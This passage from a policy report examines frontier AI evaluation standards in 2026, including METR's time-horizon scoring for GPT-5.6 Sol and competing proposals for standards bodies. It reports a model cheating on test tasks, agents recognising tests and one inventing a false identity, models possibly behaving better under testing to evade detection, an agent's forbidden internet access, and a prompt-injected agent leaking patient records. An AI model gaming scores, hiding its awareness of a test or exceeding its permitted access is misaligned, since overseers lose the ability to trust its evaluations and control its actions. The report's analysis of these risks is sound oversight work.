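| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
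| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Ten tasks would each take a person 16 hours. The model solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Suppose its odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success. Counting cheating as failure gives odds of 4 to 6 and a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the three tasks on which the model cheated gives odds of 4 to 3 and a horizon of about 21 hours. Counting cheating as success gives odds of 7 to 3 and a horizon of about 37 hours.

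Each rule has a weakness. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. In an assessment of hacking ability, it would also hide the cheating, which may itself be evidence of skill. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for fooling the scorer. When METR left such tasks out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

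METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

A test standard would have to define cheating, specify who checks for it, and set how it affects the score. It would also have to fix the instructions, because METR thinks their wording can change how often a model cheats. The choice of tasks matters too, as when METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new test software in January. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The standard would also need a maximum horizon above which testers report only that the tasks are too short. With these rules, two institutes might both report about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would still not know how many tasks it could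 have solved without cheating.

### What a written protocol can fix

Differences in prompts, tools and scoring are the easiest to deal with, because a protocol can specify all three. It can set the same prompt for every team or, if the aim is to measure a model's full ability, the same number of hours to improve the prompt. It can also specify which provider to use, since companies that serve the same model may compress it differently and so change what it can do.

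A protocol alone cannot solve unequal access, because it can list the access that a test requires, but only a law or a contract can oblige a company to provide it. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. An institute with only the public product could not repeat that test. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that allowed OpenAI to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

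The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by using models that anyone can download, but the members still had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but they did not choose the models or the measures, and the records show no right to rerun the test. In the third exercise, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own. A protocol could guarantee each member a say in the design and a right to rerun the test, though members would also need staff and computing power to use that right.

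Some test material has to stay secret. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and the details of successful jailbreaks. As with the laboratory trials, publishing this material could help attackers. Developers might also train on published questions, which would inflate later scores. Institutes could first compare their methods on a harmless public test, then share the secret test among a few trusted members. Countries outside that group would have to accept the result without checking it.

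The hardest problem is that models can recognise a test. In the English part of the fraud and data-leak exercise, agents showed at least seven times that they knew they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity, applied for an American social security number, and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. A model could also behave better in a test than in use, which would be more dangerous because the test would make it look safer than it is.

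A protocol can require realistic tools and a count of how often a model mentions being tested, but it cannot detect when a model recognises the test without mentioning it. NAAIMES considers measuring this an open research problem. Ten institutes running the same test could therefore agree closely on a misleading score. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no test before release can settle this, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

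## Proposals for a common standards body

A shared protocol can remove many of the differences between two institutes' test scores, but somebody has to write it, update it and persuade others to use it. For most products, from screws to medical devices, an established system of international committees does this work. In 2026, companies and governments proposed several faster alternatives for frontier AI. They disagreed about who should belong to a common body and whether it should only measure models or also be able to stop them.

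### How ISO, IEC and the European committees work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations made up of national bodies, one per country. Their joint subcommittee on AI is called SC 42. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

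A standard starts with a proposal from a member. Experts from the national delegations write a draft, the members comment, and the experts revise it until the members are ready to vote. The text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If SC 42's 39 participating members all voted and nobody else did, ten countries could block a standard. The process usually takes about three years. Committees normally review a standard every five years after that, though they can start a review earlier.

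Three years is a long time to develop an AI standard. If a committee had begun in 2024 to write a hacking test based on the Cybench puzzles, the standard would have come out in 2027, when the puzzles might no longer distinguish between leading models. Most readers would also have had to buy it, because ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards.

Delegates mostly come from general standards organisations, which know less about AI than the safety institutes do and consult companies in their own countries. The 2024 paper warns that this could let industry capture the process. Companies also take part directly. OpenAI, for example, is active in SC 42, as it explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

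SC 42's two best-known standards on risk date from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main management standard for AI, and auditors can certify companies that meet it. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidelines to AI, but it contains no requirements, so companies can't be certified against it. Both standards apply to a hospital's appointment software as well as to a frontier model, and neither specifies how to test whether a model can help build a weapon or how much risk is too much. OpenAI describes its approach to frontier risks as informed by ISO 42001, but another company could follow the same standard and choose entirely different thresholds.

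In Europe, two committees called CEN and CENELEC write standards at the European Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the rules it covers. The Commission asked for standards under the AI Act in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committees missed. Their first draft reached public consultation in October 2025 and covered quality management. The request concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a European standard.

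### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Who takes part | Powers over developers | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | US government and frontier developers | None at first; later it could keep a model off the US market | Cyber, biological and other threats | Proposed in July |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not set out | Tests, incident reports, auditors | Reported in September; launch hoped for by early 2027 |
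| OpenAI's common measurements | National institutes, led by the US | None | Automated AI research, human oversight, incidents | Proposed in September |
| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and other founders | None | Criteria for checking compliance with existing standards | Founded |
| UK work on best practice | The UK institute, developers and other governments | None | Safe development of models | Announced in October |
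| US centre, CAISSI | A federal agency | None; its guidance is voluntary | Testing, guidelines, incidents | Active |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | None | Internal and external audits | Signed in September |
| Hazard scale | US agencies | Compulsory safeguards and resident examiners | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Proposed in November |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stronger standards body than any other company leader has. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes a US organisation, overseen by the federal government, that would write tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and start-ups and universities working below that level would be exempt. Developers would share new models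 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

This gives a foreign developer a reason to cooperate only if it wants American customers. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a further incentive. A US-led international forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). The offer loses its value if a country can get equally good models elsewhere.

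OpenAI has been more cautious about giving a government body power over releases. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes the company's June plan for federal law, which would require the US testing centre to evaluate the most capable models and recommend mitigations, but "not to approve or block deployments".

Hassabis cited FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, as a possible model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used the same model for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information, a technology news site, reported the plan in September, citing unnamed sources. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight but planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the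 Trump administration.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker if the government doesn't back the Standards Authority. FINRA can expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally can't deal in securities with the public, because federal law requires membership. A federal agency also oversees FINRA's rules. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that left the Standards Authority, or refused to join, could keep selling its models.

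Civil-society groups objected to self-regulation before the plan became public. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to require independent audits. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) also calls for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and promises to build voluntary industry standards in the meantime, "with or without government support". He presents the two as complementary, but a legislator who opposes regulation could cite the voluntary body as a reason to wait.

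The White House accord, which the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump, is also voluntary. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. Auditors would still need a common test to reach comparable verdicts. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want stricter rules, but AP expects these to be hard to pass, partly because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

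The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, has the narrower task of writing specifications that turn existing standards into criteria an outside assessor can check. For instance, where a standard requires a company to "monitor" its AI, a specification might list the logs the assessor should see. OpenAI, one of the foundation's founders, hopes the specifications will let countries trust each other's assessments. Better criteria would make certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 easier to compare, but that standard sets no limit on risk, and the criteria could not add one.

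### What the British and American agencies are doing

The UK AI Security Institute set out its plans on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to work out good practice with developers and other governments, and that practice could later inform formal standards. This could shorten the usual process, because a committee would start from methods already tried. The institute stresses that it does not want to impose requirements. The government's wider plans are similarly tentative. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complains that they contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

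The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, the US standards institute, which says its work on what it now calls super intelligence includes testing models and developing guidelines and standards.

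On 16 October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The document's definitions may prove more useful internationally than the practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May appears to count as a control incident.

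If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and an agent obeys it by sending out patients' records, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the US definition of a control incident excludes it. It might still count as a serious incident in Europe, so two countries could publish different totals for the same events. Reporting is also voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies ask companies to share control incidents and near misses, in addition to what the law already requires.

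### The hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal from November, objects that each company decides for itself which models are dangerous and how well to protect them. Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, with compulsory safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

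The proposal is modeled on two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how much radioactive material they hold and whether an accident could cause serious harm beyond the site, across the site or only near the accident. The Centers for Disease Control uses four biosafety levels, which range from work with microbes that rarely harm healthy adults to work with viruses such as Ebola. Laboratories need stricter protection at each level.

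A government scale would fix one fault of company thresholds, which can put the same model in different classes depending on who made it. But unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a model can become more dangerous when a user connects it to new tools or finds a better prompt. Biologists have had a milder version of this problem. In 2020 the World Health Organization moved away from matching each microbe to a fixed biosafety level, because the risk also depends on what a laboratory does with it.

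The six-month deadline is another weakness. The international network of institutes took 20 months from its launch to finish its first guidance, which covers only automatically scored tests. American agencies could publish levels much faster, but they would have to use experts' judgement in place of much of the missing evidence. The scale would also describe a model before safeguards, so examiners would still need methods like those in the filter safety case to find out how much risk remains after them.

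### China's proposals

China has published its own guidance and wants a common standards body to have a different membership. Its national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Most Western companies' thresholds leave out the number of users, which affects risk. Like those thresholds, the framework's grades are not probabilities.

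In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its possible seat. A year later, China was still calling for a global body open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, ITPro reported.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes a fuller case for broad membership. It came from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, Chinese universities and some European academics. They argue that AI risks cross borders while countries differ in wealth, expertise and priorities, and they want a system centred on the United Nations. They also criticise export controls for making countries less willing to cooperate.

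China is a main target of those controls, so it would benefit from that argument. American proposals serve national interests just as openly. In ANI's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, OpenAI argues that leadership on standards will decide whether the United States "shapes the global AI framework". A proposal that helps its sponsor can still be sound, but neither government is likely to accept the other as a neutral host for a standards body.

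Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence that the danger from AI is growing shows why a common measure is needed. They cite a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but these counts aren't adjusted for the growth in AI use and press coverage over those years.

The UN has already partly separated assessment from negotiation. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy. The panel can judge published research, but it cannot make a company hand over a model before release.

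The United States and China also held direct official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, alongside unofficial meetings of experts. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

### Who should be a member?

The 2024 paper on safety institutes compares three possible memberships for a standards body. It rates each on responsiveness (how well the body could keep up with AI), legitimacy (whether the countries and groups affected would trust it) and expertise.

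| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US-aligned countries (including the US) and the EU, which signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The worldwide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

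These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, the table rates the first group's legitimacy as low, but the accompanying discussion says only that the group's exclusivity might "slightly decrease" it. The comparison still helps to explain the choices made in 2026. OpenAI's plan to build on the safety institutes resembles the first model, China's proposals have the broad membership of the third, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing fits the paper's recommendation for the second.

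The paper suggests combining speed with legitimacy by letting the smaller group write a standard and then submit it to SC 42. This would save drafting time, but other countries would be asked to approve a text they had no part in writing, and ten of them could be enough to defeat it. Inviting a few of them to choose the tasks and rerun the tests would slow the drafting but might prevent that defeat.

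Recent events have also cast doubt on the paper's assumption that allied countries would agree on safety thresholds relatively easily because they share values. In September 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the UK institute was testing the latest generation again in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the access would last, the minister said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

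The UK institute illustrates the tension between expertise and independence. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose products it judges. A tester in that position may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

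Company experts know the models best, and their influence could extend to almost every body discussed here. OpenAI participates in SC 42, helped found the Appia Foundation and an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, and reportedly helped plan the Standards Authority. A committee that excluded company experts would lose much of its knowledge. It could instead let them explain how a test works but allow only people without a financial interest to vote on scoring rules. Resident federal examiners could also provide expertise, because they would learn the systems from the inside without working for the developer, though years spent in one company might make them less critical of it.

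Broad membership also makes secrecy harder. The body would have to limit test questions about weapons to a few people, so most members would vote on a standard without being able to check some of its most important results.

### Can experts agree on a measure and leave the limit to states?

OpenAI's proposal of 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, relies on this separation. It concerns frontier models and especially AI systems that increasingly do the work of developing their own successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three subjects for common standards:

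- how much of a company's AI research is automated, and how fast this is changing
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

The standards "would not be licenses", and each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. Countries without an agreed limit could then at least exchange comparable figures. OpenAI points to aviation and finance, where countries share technical standards and keep their authority. The aviation example is weaker than it seems, because American and European regulators rely partly on common limits when they recognise each other's certificates. Nuclear power is closer to what OpenAI describes, because experts agreed on how to calculate the frequency of core damage and each national regulator decided how strict to be.

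Even this proposal does not fully separate measures from limits, because deciding which research "should" trigger a human review means setting a threshold, however technical the decision looks. The proposed membership is also political. According to Constantin, OpenAI would build on institutes in ten countries, including Germany and India, which were not listed as members of the existing network. OpenAI's list omitted the European Union, which is a member and enforces binding rules on frontier models.

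Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in a post that developers compare models by perplexity, on which better models score lower. They would agree not to go below a common level until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). No other developer was reported to have agreed when the post appeared. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for industry-wide limits. They argued that OpenAI's own pause in September had been costly, and that common standards would let a developer be careful without losing ground to rivals (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

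OpenAI published figures for its models on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning that the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain for the model as a coin toss.

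The figures come from code that OpenAI keeps private, so competitors cannot calculate their own. If OpenAI shared the code, competitors could train their models on it. A neutral body could solve this by keeping a set of texts secret and running every model on it. Developers normally want their models to do well on a test, but under a ceiling on ability, a developer that wants to continue development benefits if its model looks weaker than it is, for example because the test texts are unlike its training data. A measure that experts had found reliable could therefore become unreliable once a government or an industry agreement attached consequences to it.

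The choice of scoring rule can also decide whether a company may sell a model. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If a government allowed models only up to 100 hours, this model would pass if cheating counted as failure and be banned if it counted as success. Governments and companies would therefore have strong reason to lobby the experts who choose the rule. ISO standards have long attracted such pressure because lawmakers can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in law.

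A common body's choice of what to measure also restricts which limits governments can use later. If it reports only what models can do, a government that wants to cap expected deaths or losses has no estimate to compare with its cap. Richer countries could commission the missing estimates of attackers, defences and damage, but poorer ones would mostly have to adopt a limit set by others.

Experts could settle much if governments first agreed on the question. They could fix the tasks and report the results, with their uncertainty, under each defensible scoring rule before any country set its limit. This would make it harder to adjust the method to get a convenient result. But an institute without access to the model still couldn't test it. Britain's experience suggests that a founding agreement should guarantee members access for testing and specify what happens if a company or its government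 refuses.
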